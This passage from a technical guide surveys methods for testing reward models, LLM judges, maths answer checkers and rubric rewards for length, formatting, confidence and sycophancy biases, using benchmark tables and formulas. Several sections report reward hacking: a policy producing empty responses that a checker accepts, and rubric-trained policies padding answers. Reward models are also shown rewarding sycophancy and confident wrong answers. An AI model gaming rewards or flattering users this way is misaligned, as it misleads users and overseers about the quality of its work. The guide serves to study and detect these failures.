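The two-by-two design is missing one cell because the experiment has no verbose incorrect solutions. If a reward model penalises length, it should reject a verbose wrong solution even more often than a concise one. If it rejected both equally often, the problem might lie in the verbose correct solutions. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote these with instructions to add explanation and context, and it may well have introduced mistakes when writing 300 extra words about a simple sum. Checking each added step would show whether the reward models were penalising length or errors. Fein and colleagues also crossed correctness with expressions of uncertainty, and that design needs every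 combination too.

### JudgeBiasBench and Arena-StyleConflict

JudgeBiasBench extends the idea to 12 kinds of bias. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 500 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference for each kind. For biases other than length, they excluded pairs in which the rejected answer was more than twice as long as the chosen one.

For traits such as length and formatting, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, weakening the trait in the better one and adding it to the worse one. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the rewritten pairs. Zhou and colleagues kept only those on which it agreed with the original human choice, which left 291 of the 500 pairs for length and 304 for formatting, which they call "beauty". Their measure is the *bias sensitivity rate*, the share of originally correct judgments that become wrong after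 the rewrite:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{pairs judged correctly before the rewrite and wrongly after it}}{\text{pairs judged correctly before the rewrite}}$$

| Judge or reward model | BSR, length | BSR, formatting | Accuracy on original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.2% | 35.2% | 83.1% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 21.4% | 50.2% | 79.8% |
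| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 83.9% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 83.8% |

The accuracies cover all the kinds of bias that apply to each model. The top two reward models are equally accurate on the original pairs, but the rewrites for length mislead one of them more than twice as often as the other.

That model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, is the one Fein and colleagues call AllenAI-Llama-8B. It had the largest penalty for length on school maths, yet here it often switched to the worse answer when that answer became longer. It may favour length in general conversation and penalise it in maths. Shortening the better answer may also have removed something useful, in which case some of the switches were reasonable. JudgeBiasBench can't distinguish these explanations, because it never makes the better answer longer and the worse one shorter. For the same reason, a reward model that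 penalised length on every prompt would score very well.

The bias sensitivity rate (BSR) also counts only changes from right to wrong. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, across the nine kinds of bias that apply to reward models, 288 judgments changed from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, a net loss of 45 in 3,004 pairs, or 1.5 percentage points, although the overall BSR is 11.4%. Many of these changes may come from close calls that any rewrite could tip either way. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, the counts were 588 and 161, a net loss of 14.2 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance. A tester should report both counts.

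Arena-StyleConflict uses answers from Arena without rewriting them. To build it, *BIASREDUCER* filtered Arena votes for English, single-turn conversations that weren't about code and in which the voter clearly preferred one answer. It then kept the pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much Markdown. The final set has 1,000 pairs.

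The set has the considerable advantage of using real answers, but its scores are hard to interpret because it includes only pairs in which voters chose the shorter answer. Always choosing the shorter answer would score 100%. A perfect judge of quality would probably score much less, because selecting votes against the longer answer also selects mistaken votes. Suppose the longer answer is better in 65% of eligible pairs and voters choose the better answer 75% of the time. Voters then prefer the shorter answer in 42.5% of pairs ($0.35 \times 0.75 + 0.65 \times 0.25$), but it is both preferred and better in only 26.25%. A perfect judge would therefore agree with 26.25/42.5, or 62%, of the votes in the set. Adding a matching set in which voters chose the longer answer would catch a reward model that merely preferred short answers.

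*BIASREDUCER* tests five reward models on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, this set, and the seven JudgeBiasBench subsets that concern an answer's surface qualities. The figures below are accuracies, and the domain-weighted column is calculated from the paper's results for each domain.

| Reward model | RM-Bench hard, prompts weighted equally | RM-Bench hard, domains weighted equally | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
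|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 54.9% | 22.9% | 73.9% |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% | 46.9% | 50.7% | 57.8% |
| GRM-8B | 50.9% | 46.0% | 34.1% | 70.1% |
| GRM-3B | 48.9% | 44.4% | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 37.8% | 20.3% | 63.2% |

The Skywork model is the best of the five on two benchmarks but next to last on Arena-StyleConflict. InternLM2-7B is best on Arena-StyleConflict and worst on JudgeBiasBench. A developer who used only one of these benchmarks to choose a reward model could easily pick one that did badly on the others. It is safer to build a crossed test from the prompts the policy will train on.

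### What else changes with the style

A crossed test assumes that an answer keeps its substance when its style changes. The average lengths of RM-Bench's correct answers, in tokens, make this doubtful:

| Domain | Concise | Detailed | Detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 351 | 423 |
| Safety | 25 | 172 | 385 |
| Maths | 319 | 500 | 720 |
| Code | 503 | 628 | 664 |

In chat, summarising removed almost 90% of the text, so a hard comparison can pair one accurate sentence with a full explanation that contains one error. If the user wanted the explanation and the error is minor, preferring the longer answer isn't obviously a mistake. Low accuracy on hard chat comparisons may therefore partly reflect a preference for coverage. This objection applies less to code, because the concise programs are only about 20% shorter and a program that fails its tests is wrong however good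 its explanation is.

Removing Markdown should delete only symbols and line breaks, but in the safety domain it shortened the answers by more than half. The plain-text version can lose content, as it does in the benchmark's own version of the cat question. The Markdown answer describes the sealed box, the Geiger counter, the poison and the hammer, and the plain-text answer omits them all. Comparing these two styles therefore tests content as well as formatting.

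Rewriting can also change how wrong an answer is. In one coding example, the detailed wrong answer falsely claims that Python's rounding function rounds halves away from zero. The concise version has the same faulty code but omits the claim, so it contains one fewer error. The correctness checks that Liu and colleagues describe in detail come before the style rewrites. A tester should repeat them afterwards on all six answers, rate each answer for accuracy and coverage, and have people judge a sample of the hard comparisons to see how often they prefer the concise correct answer.

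GPT-4o wrote nearly all of the answers in RM-Bench and all of their style variants. This helps in most domains because its habits can't reveal which answer is correct. The exception is harmful requests, where GPT-4o wrote the refusals and a different model wrote the harmful answers. But because GPT-4o is the main writer, RM-Bench tests only GPT-4o's idea of a concise or elaborate answer. Fein and colleagues found that rewards correlate with how typical a response is of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. A reward model that ignores GPT-4o's headings and bullet points may still respond to another model's style, so it would be better to have several models write each version.

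The design also leaves out concise answers with Markdown. Without them, a tester can't tell whether a reward model that rewards bold text in long answers also rewards it in short ones, where it is more likely to be decoration. Liu and colleagues also noticed that one reward model strongly preferred answers consisting only of code, a preference that none of RM-Bench's three styles was designed to test.

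## Testing whether the reward responds to changes in substance and honesty

A reward model that gave every response the same score would pass every test for surface bias, so a tester also has to change the substance of a response and check that the score changes. Crossed benchmarks do part of this by including wrong answers, but two attempts at the same maths problem usually differ in more than correctness, so a small, targeted edit shows more precisely what the reward responds to.

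### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen and colleagues propose two measures for LLM judges. *Invariance* is how often a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that preserves the construct, and *sensitivity* is how often it changes its verdict after an edit that changes the construct. If $J(x)$ is the judge's verdict on item $x$, and $\mathcal{T}_I$ and $\mathcal{T}_C$ are the two families of edits, then

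$$\text{Inv}(J) = \Pr_{x,\;T \in \mathcal{T}_I}\big[J(Tx) = J(x)\big], \qquad \text{Sens}(J) = \Pr_{x,\;T \in \mathcal{T}_C}\big[J(Tx) \neq J(x)\big]$$

Take the answer "No, 91 = 7 × 13" and a judge that rates accuracy. Putting the equation in bold belongs to the first family, and changing 13 to 17 belongs to the second. There are four possible combinations:

| | High sensitivity | Low sensitivity |
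|---|---|---|
| High invariance | Valid | Insensitive: stable, but measuring something else |
| Low invariance | Unstable: may be reacting to any edit | Invalid |

A test for surface bias measures only whether a judge's scores stay the same when surface features change, so it can't distinguish a valid judge from one that also ignores substance. Chen and colleagues construct a judge for every possible combination of invariance to surface features and sensitivity to substance, which proves that neither limits the other.

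They also argue that no single number can replace reporting both invariance and sensitivity. A judge that always returns the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse. Both average 0.5, although neither measures what it is meant to. This rules out the average but not other summaries, such as the smaller of the two values, which is 0 for both judges. The better reason to report both values is that the smaller one doesn't show which fault a judge has. It is 0.40 for a judge with an invariance of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.40, and also for a judge with those values swapped.

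Sensitivity is informative only when compared with the rate of unwanted changes, $1 - \text{Inv}$. A judge that changed 30% of its verdicts at random would have a sensitivity of 0.30 and an invariance of 0.70. Sensitivity also counts changes in the wrong direction, so a judge that rated an answer higher after someone added an error would count as sensitive.

### What seven judges missed

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges detect scientific claims that go beyond their evidence. Some of their edits widen a claim's *scope*, the range of situations it covers, for instance by changing "some" to "all". Others raise its *strength*, how firmly it is stated, for instance by deleting "may".

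One family of language models wrote the edits, and a second checked that the facts had stayed the same. Three people who didn't know which sentence had been edited then decided whether either sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. In an earlier version of the procedure, the checking model made this decision, and it rejected all 12 strength edits it checked. Its responses identified each change but described it as unimportant. Tests built that way would contain only edits that models already classify as important.

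The annotators labelled 478 pairs, and any two of them agreed about 85% of the time. A majority confirmed the intended effect for 246 edits meant to change the claim and for 96 controls. Seven judges from a third set of model families then graded the sentences. Chen and colleagues converted each judge's grades into verdicts using a threshold that kept that judge's invariance at 0.90 or above.

On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of the harmless edits (invariance 0.945) and 31.9% of the edits that made a claim overreach (sensitivity 0.319).

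| Edit | Type | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | Strength | 37.9% |
| Restate one observation as a general fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Add a word such as "substantially" | Strength | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Strength | 21.0% |
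| Change the order of clauses | Control | 8.4% |
| Make the wording more formal | Control | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | Control | 2.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive judge, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout was the least, at 0.093. When Haiku graded the same sentence twice, the grades matched only 41% of the time. Noise doesn't explain its lead, though, because Haiku changed only 8.3% of its verdicts on the controls. All seven judges are relatively small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better.

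Average sensitivity was 0.383 for scope edits and 0.262 for strength edits, a gap of 0.121 with an interval from 0.052 to 0.189. All seven judges were more sensitive to scope edits, although for one the gap was only 0.003. Length doesn't seem to explain the gap. Scope edits tended to lengthen the sentence, and the judges graded longer sentences slightly more favourably, which should have made scope edits harder to catch.

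The boundary between scope and strength edits is less certain. Removing the conditions of an observation counts as a strength edit here, but it also widens the range of situations a claim covers, and judges caught it about as often as they caught scope edits. Counting it as a scope edit would raise the gap between the two types to about 0.16. The finding that judges overlook missing hedges and added intensifiers is therefore more reliable than any exact figure for scope and strength.

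The invariance figure doesn't measure the effect of length. Chen and colleagues had planned two controls that lengthened sentences, but dropped both because annotators disagreed too often about whether the claim had changed. Early versions of the padding included phrases like "as is well known", which assert something the evidence didn't. After a filter removed such phrases, one annotator in three still thought that describing a thing more precisely changed the claim. People may not agree on what counts as harmless padding, even in single sentences. The results also cover only scientific claims from four unnamed domains.

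Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues tested the sensitivity of judges in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), before Chen and colleagues, who believe they are the first to measure it. In the earlier study, five evaluator models judged 2,400 answers damaged in 22 different ways, and they missed the drop in quality more than half the time on average. Chen and colleagues add the matched controls and the human decisions about direction.

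### From verdicts to scores

Stiennon and colleagues used edited summaries to measure how a reward model responds to small changes in quality, but they didn't include a set of harmless edits for comparison. A tester who adds one has to decide how large a change in score counts, because a reward model rarely gives two different texts exactly the same score. If any change counted, the model's invariance under the formulas above would be close to 0 and its sensitivity close to 1.

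Let $\Delta$ be the score after an edit minus the score before it, and let every edit in $\mathcal{T}_C$ make the response worse. With a threshold $\tau$, the two measures become

$$\text{Inv}(\tau) = \Pr_{\mathcal{T}_I}\big[\,|\Delta| \le \tau\,\big], \qquad \text{Sens}(\tau) = \Pr_{\mathcal{T}_C}\big[\,\Delta < -\tau\,\big]$$

This version counts only changes in the right direction. Here are invented results for one reward model:

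| Threshold | Invariance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

Suppose a second reward model has a sensitivity of 0.55 at an invariance of 0.95, which is better than the first model's sensitivity at that invariance. A developer who had measured the first model only at a threshold of 0.1 would compare its sensitivity of 0.65 with the second model's 0.55 and choose the wrong model. Chen and colleagues therefore compare judges at similar invariance, or over the whole range of thresholds. For a reward model, the tester can use half of the harmless edits to find the threshold that gives an invariance of 0.95, then measure sensitivity and invariance on the remaining edits.

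A single threshold would not work for all reward models, because they use different scales. Fein and colleagues report that the average gap between chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 was 10.7 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 2.8 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, so a 1-point change is small for the first model but large for the second.

Training on the reward doesn't use a threshold, so the tester should also compare the average score changes from the two kinds of edit.

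The edits should match the property being tested. For the list of state capitals, a tester could replace one capital with another city to test accuracy, or delete ten capitals to test coverage. Reordering the states would be a suitable control.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses both kinds of edit to train reward models. It improves or degrades one quality of an answer at a time and labels the better version as preferred. It also pairs answers with an unrelated question, so the differences between them shouldn't affect the score. The paper warns that changing a quality can also change surface traits, so a tester should check the length and formatting of edited responses. If a developer has trained the reward model on such edits, the test should use types that the training data didn't include.

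### Confident and hedged answers

Fein and colleagues apply similar reasoning to honesty. Let $C$ be a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $+U$ an added expression of uncertainty. If a reward model is capable of judging the question, they expect

$$R(C) \ge R(C{+}U) \ge R(I{+}U) \ge R(I)$$

OpenAI (2025) gives the same order in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, with "no answer" between the hedged right answer and the hedged wrong one. A scoring prompt in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reserves its lowest honesty rating for confident answers that are entirely wrong.

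Fein and colleagues tested the ordering by comparing "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" on four sets of questions covering maths, general knowledge and reasoning. The first two columns of figures below show their results, averaged over the four sets.

| Reward model | Preferred hedged wrong to confident wrong | Preferred hedged correct to confident wrong | Accuracy lost when the correct answer was hedged |
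|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |

All five models preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong ones overall. The only exception on an individual dataset was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which chose the hedged version 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and three of the five models then chose the confident wrong answer more than half the time.

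The reward model's preference for confidence hardly depended on whether it could identify the correct answer. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the correct answer higher 99.7% of the time when it could identify that answer and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't.

We can work out what such scores would teach a policy. Suppose it has one candidate answer, which is correct with probability $p$, and must choose whether to hedge. Hedging costs $a = R(C) - R(C{+}U)$ if the answer is correct and gains $b = R(I{+}U) - R(I)$ if it is wrong, so it raises the expected reward when

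$$(1-p)\,b > p\,a$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the policy should hedge whenever $p$ is below 0.75. But if the reward model also scores the confident version higher when the answer is wrong, $b$ is negative, and hedging lowers the expected reward even when the policy is almost certain to be wrong.

The hedged sentence in this test is also several words longer than the direct one, and some of these reward models penalise length. An equally long confident opening, such as "I'm completely certain, and I can confirm that the answer is…", would help to separate the effect of hedging from the effect of length. Length and confidence are also linked in training, where Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty made a policy overconfident.

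### Stated confidence and agreement with the user

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of explicitly stated confidence in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by adding random confidence scores to responses from RewardBench. When two copies of a response differed only in that score, reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, whether the response was the benchmark's chosen or rejected answer.

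Fein and colleagues adapted this test, replacing the numbers with "low", "medium" and "high" because some models gave higher scores to particular numbers. For each question, they recorded whether the reward model ranked the correct answer first and which confidence label it scored highest on that answer. The rank correlation between the two was 0.350 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.271 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 0.182 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 0.068 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and about zero for DeBERTa.

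A higher correlation means that the reward model favours confidence more on questions it can answer. It doesn't directly show how the model treats confident mistakes, because only correct answers are labelled. A perfect reward model would rank every correct answer first and prefer "high" on all of them, so there would be no variation to correlate. A tester should also put the labels on wrong answers, as Leng and colleagues did, and report those preferences separately.

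To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added the user's suggested answer to the question, in the form "I think the answer is…". They kept only questions the reward model had answered correctly without the suggestion.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
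| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The ideal figures are 0% and 100%. AllenAI-Llama-8B shows the clearest sycophancy because it accepted almost all of the correct suggestions and most of the wrong ones. DeBERTa's 63.3% is harder to interpret. Even with a correct suggestion, which should have made these questions easier, the model got about 40% of them wrong, so any extra sentence in the prompt may disrupt its scores. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead would control for this.

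The rates also depend on the subject. Skywork-Llama-8B accepted 51.0% of wrong suggestions on the maths questions but only 11.7% on PlausibleQA. In the earlier rewriting study, reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, but the prompts expressed opinions, so agreeing wasn't necessarily a mistake. Agreement is easier to classify as an error when the questions are factual, because the answers can be checked.

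The problem may come from the preference labels. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a form of labeller bias that predicts when a learned reward will favour agreement over correctness. If the preference data includes many prompts in which the user is mistaken, a tester can count how often annotators chose the response that agreed with the mistake.

### Separating a confident tone from honesty

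A judge that marks only factual correctness should give "The answer is Paris" and "I think the answer is Paris" the same mark, because confident tone is then a surface trait. If the judge is marking honesty, the better wording depends on the evidence behind the answer.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) varied the tone of both correct and incorrect answers for judges that had a reference answer and only had to mark correctness. Hedging GPT-4's correct answers lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on them from 95.0% to 47.8%, while hedging the incorrect ones raised its accuracy from 46.8% to 87.2%. A tester who had hedged only wrong answers would have concluded that the judge handled uncertainty well, when hedging had made it more likely to mark any answer wrong, whether or not it was correct. Adding confident phrases to the correct answers lowered accuracy only to 90.1%,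 so extra words alone don't explain the drop. The larger Llama-3-70B fell only from 94.8% to 91.8% on hedged correct answers, and the wording didn't sway human judges.

Readers use tone to judge statements when they have no reference answer. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging only an AI system's wrong statements cut people's acceptance of them from 59% to 34%, without significantly affecting acceptance of correct ones. When the system chose where to hedge, it sometimes hedged correct statements, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. That result is based on only 13 statements, but it shows why a reward shouldn't simply favour hedging.

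In ordinary responses, tone is a poor guide to correctness. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7% of models' wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. A collection of such responses would contain few hedged correct answers, so a tester has to write the missing combinations of tone and correctness.

With all four versions of each answer, the tester can calculate two effects:

$$\text{tone} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[R(C)-R(C{+}U)\big] + \big[R(I)-R(I{+}U)\big]\Big)$$

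$$\text{match} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[R(C)-R(C{+}U)\big] - \big[R(I)-R(I{+}U)\big]\Big)$$

The first is the average bonus for sounding confident. The second is positive if confidence earns more on correct answers than on wrong ones. Here are two invented reward models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident correct | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Hedged correct | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Hedged wrong | 0.0 | 0.5 |
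| Confident wrong | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Tone effect | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Match effect | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Both models score every correct answer above every wrong one, so an accuracy test would not distinguish them. Model A adds the same bonus for confidence whether the answer is right or wrong. Under Model B, a policy earns more reward by hedging whenever its answer is more likely to be wrong than right. A tester should calculate the effects separately for questions the reward model can answer and questions it can't, since a model that can't recognise the correct answer can't adjust its score for tone according to whether the answer is correct.

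Correctness is only a proxy for honesty, because a lucky guess can be correct. A better test puts the evidence in the prompt. Suppose one passage reports that a drug shortened colds in a single trial of 20 people, and another reports the same result from several large trials. A reward that tracks honesty should prefer "The drug may shorten colds" after the first passage and "The drug shortens colds" after the second, whatever later research shows about the drug. Judges might well do badly on this test, since Chen and colleagues' judges missed the removal of a hedge that the evidence required more often than any other edit.

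## Testing rule-based rewards, answer checkers and rubrics

A rule-based reward doesn't learn from preference labels, so it can't pick up annotators' preference for long answers. It can still reward form, because a program checks the text of a response and only indirectly its meaning. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a reward that compared a policy's list of emotion words with a reference list. Synonyms didn't affect the score, so each extra word gave the policy another chance of a match, and it learned to write long lists. The researchers then added a length penalty.

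The problem is older than RLHF. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* recounts how researchers trained translation and summarisation systems by rewarding them for the number of words their output shared with a reference text. Some learned to produce clumsy text that scored well.

### Answer checkers

A checker for maths problems finds the final answer in a response, often by looking inside a LaTeX box, and compares it with a reference answer. Either step can fail on a correct response. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a rule-based checker marked a policy's answer of 45° wrong when the reference answer was π/4, the same angle.

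To measure this, a tester can cross correctness with format. Suppose a checker reads the box, or takes the last number in the text if there is no box. Here are invented results for 1,000 responses:

| | Answer in a box | Answer in a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts 392 of 400 | Accepts 120 of 200 |
| Wrong | Accepts 2 of 200 | Accepts 10 of 200 |

The checker rejects 2% of correct answers when they are boxed and 40% when they are in a sentence (the false negative rate). It accepts 1% of wrong answers when they are boxed and 5% when they are in a sentence (the false positive rate). Pooling the formats would give a false negative rate of 14.7% and a false positive rate of 3%, which are wrong for both formats.

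The checker accepts 524 of these responses. If the policy put every answer in a box and changed nothing else, the checker would accept about 592 ($0.98 \times 600 + 0.01 \times 400$). The average reward would rise by 6.8 percentage points even though the policy solved no additional problems.

The same effect can make reinforcement learning look more useful than it was. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, took language models from before and after reinforcement learning on maths and scored their answers to multiple-choice questions on other subjects. Lyu scored each output twice, with answer extractors copied from public code and with a new extractor that also recognised answers stated in a sentence. If $g_{\text{rep}}$ is the gain from training that the public extractor reports and $g_{\text{fix}}$ is the gain under the new one, the share of the gain due to format is

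$$\frac{g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}$$

For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain from training was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the new one, so format accounted for 82% of the gain measured with the public extractors. The original models put 26.6% of their readable answers in a box, and the trained models put 58.3% in one. When language models replaced the new extractor on a sample of the responses, format's share of the gain was 77%.

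Format explained almost none of the gain for a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different recipe, so the result doesn't apply to every model. Lyu also chose the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks they weren't written for, so the 82% can't be used to correct any published score. But a tester can easily repeat the method on a reward by storing the policy's outputs from before and after training and scoring both sets with a second extractor.

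### Measured error rates

Huang and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based checkers on responses from a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. GPT-4o decided which responses were really correct, and it agreed closely with human annotators (κ = 0.93). The false negative rates were:

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
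| Verl | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The first four datasets contain maths problems, and the last covers subjects such as physics and finance, where answers take more varied forms. The Verl checker mostly compares strings, while the other two can interpret LaTeX, which probably explains much of the gap between them. Huang and colleagues also ran the Hugging Face checker on responses from weaker models, and it rejected a smaller share of their correct answers. They attribute the difference to hard problems that only the stronger models can solve and that have answers that are harder to match by rule.

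At least 98% of the answers these checkers accepted were correct, a measure called precision. High precision doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate. If 90 of 100 responses are correct, a checker that accepts 88% of the correct ones and has a precision of 99% also accepts about 0.8 wrong answers, which is 8% of the ten wrong ones. A tester should therefore include many wrong answers in the audit set and report the false positive rate directly.

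A model-based checker, which asks a language model whether two answers match, can recognise more answer formats. Huang and colleagues used a small one to review only the answers that the Hugging Face checker had rejected. On Skywork-OR1, this reduced the false negative rate from 12.3% to 9.7%, but the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 1.2% to 4.6%. The combined checker still gave better results in training on DeepScaleR, where the policy averaged 57.3 on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0 with the rules alone. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based checker matters more when answers are harder to verify.

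Better accuracy on a fixed set of responses didn't always lead to better training. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small checker, it recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%, and its precision on them also improved. But the policy trained with it peaked at only 55.6. After about 450 training steps, the reward from the checker rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell, because the policy had learned to produce responses with no real content that the checker accepted. Checkers that gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool. An audit set for any model-based checker should include some empty and irrelevant responses, and the checker should give no reward for any of them.

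### Format rewards

Developers sometimes want to reward form. In one experiment, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to call external software tools. A tool call works only if a program can parse it, so one reward, worth 0 or 1, checked that the output had the required structure. Another, from −3 to 3, compared the chosen tool and its settings with the correct ones.

The format reward in this experiment is a valid measure of format. The difficulty comes from adding it to the correctness reward, because the total doesn't show which of the two improved. Suppose each is worth 0 or 1:

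| | Correct format | Correct answer | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 0.90 |
| After run A | 90% | 40% | 1.30 |
| After run B | 50% | 80% | 1.30 |

A developer who plotted only the total would see the same improvement in both runs, even though the policy learned nothing about the task in run A.

The training algorithm loses the distinction as well. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common choice for rule-based rewards, samples several responses to each prompt and gives response $i$ the advantage

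$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Liu and colleagues point out that with two responses, total rewards of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all produce advantages of about (−0.71, 0.71). A response that beats the other on both format and correctness therefore gets the same advantage as one that beats it on format alone. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that many different combinations of rewards produce the same advantages if the developer adds the rewards before normalising them.

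GDPO instead normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which doubles the advantages in the (0, 2) case. In the tool-calling experiment, it improved both format and correctness compared with GRPO. But it doesn't always recover the lost information. If two responses are correct but badly formatted and a third is wrong but well formatted, the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they still add up to zero. Liu and colleagues, who give this example, suggest instead that separate normalisation would preserve the difference.

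Giving format a small weight also offers limited protection when rewards are normalized across the responses to each prompt. Suppose the reward is correctness plus 0.01 times format, and all four responses to a hard problem are wrong but three have the right format. Their rewards are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5, the same as with a weight of 1. With the small weight, format hardly matters only when some responses are right and others wrong. *EFRame* (2025) describes the same problem with length rewards, which can reward a wrong answer for being shorter than other wrong answers.

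A developer can avoid this by giving the format reward only when the answer is correct. Liu and colleagues found that this kind of condition worked better than putting a larger weight on the reward they cared about more. It also makes individual totals easier to interpret, since 0 means a wrong answer, 1 a correct answer in the wrong format, and 2 a correct answer in the right format. Averages can still mix the two rewards, so a tester should record format and correctness separately throughout training. The tester should also check whether format affects the correctness reward, because a checker that reads only the box will count some changes in format as correct answers. Lyu cites an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which rewarding a policy just for producing a box improved its score on a maths benchmark about half as much as the true reward did.

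### Rubrics and length

A rubric is a checklist written for a particular prompt. It makes automatic rewards possible for questions without a single right answer, such as requests for medical advice. OpenAI used a related method for safety training in 2024. A language model checked replies for features such as a short apology or a judgmental tone, and a formula turned the results into part of the reward.

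Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. If $g_k$ is 1 when an LLM judge decides that item $k$ describes the response and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the item's weight, which is negative for undesirable features, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Consider a rubric with ten equally weighted items. Nine require particular facts, and one requires that the response contain no false statements. A response with five of the facts and no errors scores 0.6. Now add five sentences, each with a 20% chance of supplying another required fact and a 5% chance of being false. The new facts raise the expected score by 0.10. The chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%, which lowers the expected score by about 0.02. Adding the sentences therefore raises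 the expected score by about 0.08, even if most of them are useless. Once the response contains one error, further errors don't lower the score.

Real rubrics can be just as lopsided. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 items from 500 medical rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight was for the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for the absence of errors or unwanted content. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on rubrics of this kind, using a strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The policy satisfied more presence items (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer absence items (49.6%, down from 51.6%).

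Across responses to the same prompt at different stages of training, length correlated 0.525 with the share of presence items satisfied and −0.005 with the share of absence items satisfied. This fits the explanation above, but length and presence scores both rose during training, which could by itself produce the correlation. A more direct test would be to add sentences to the responses and score them again.

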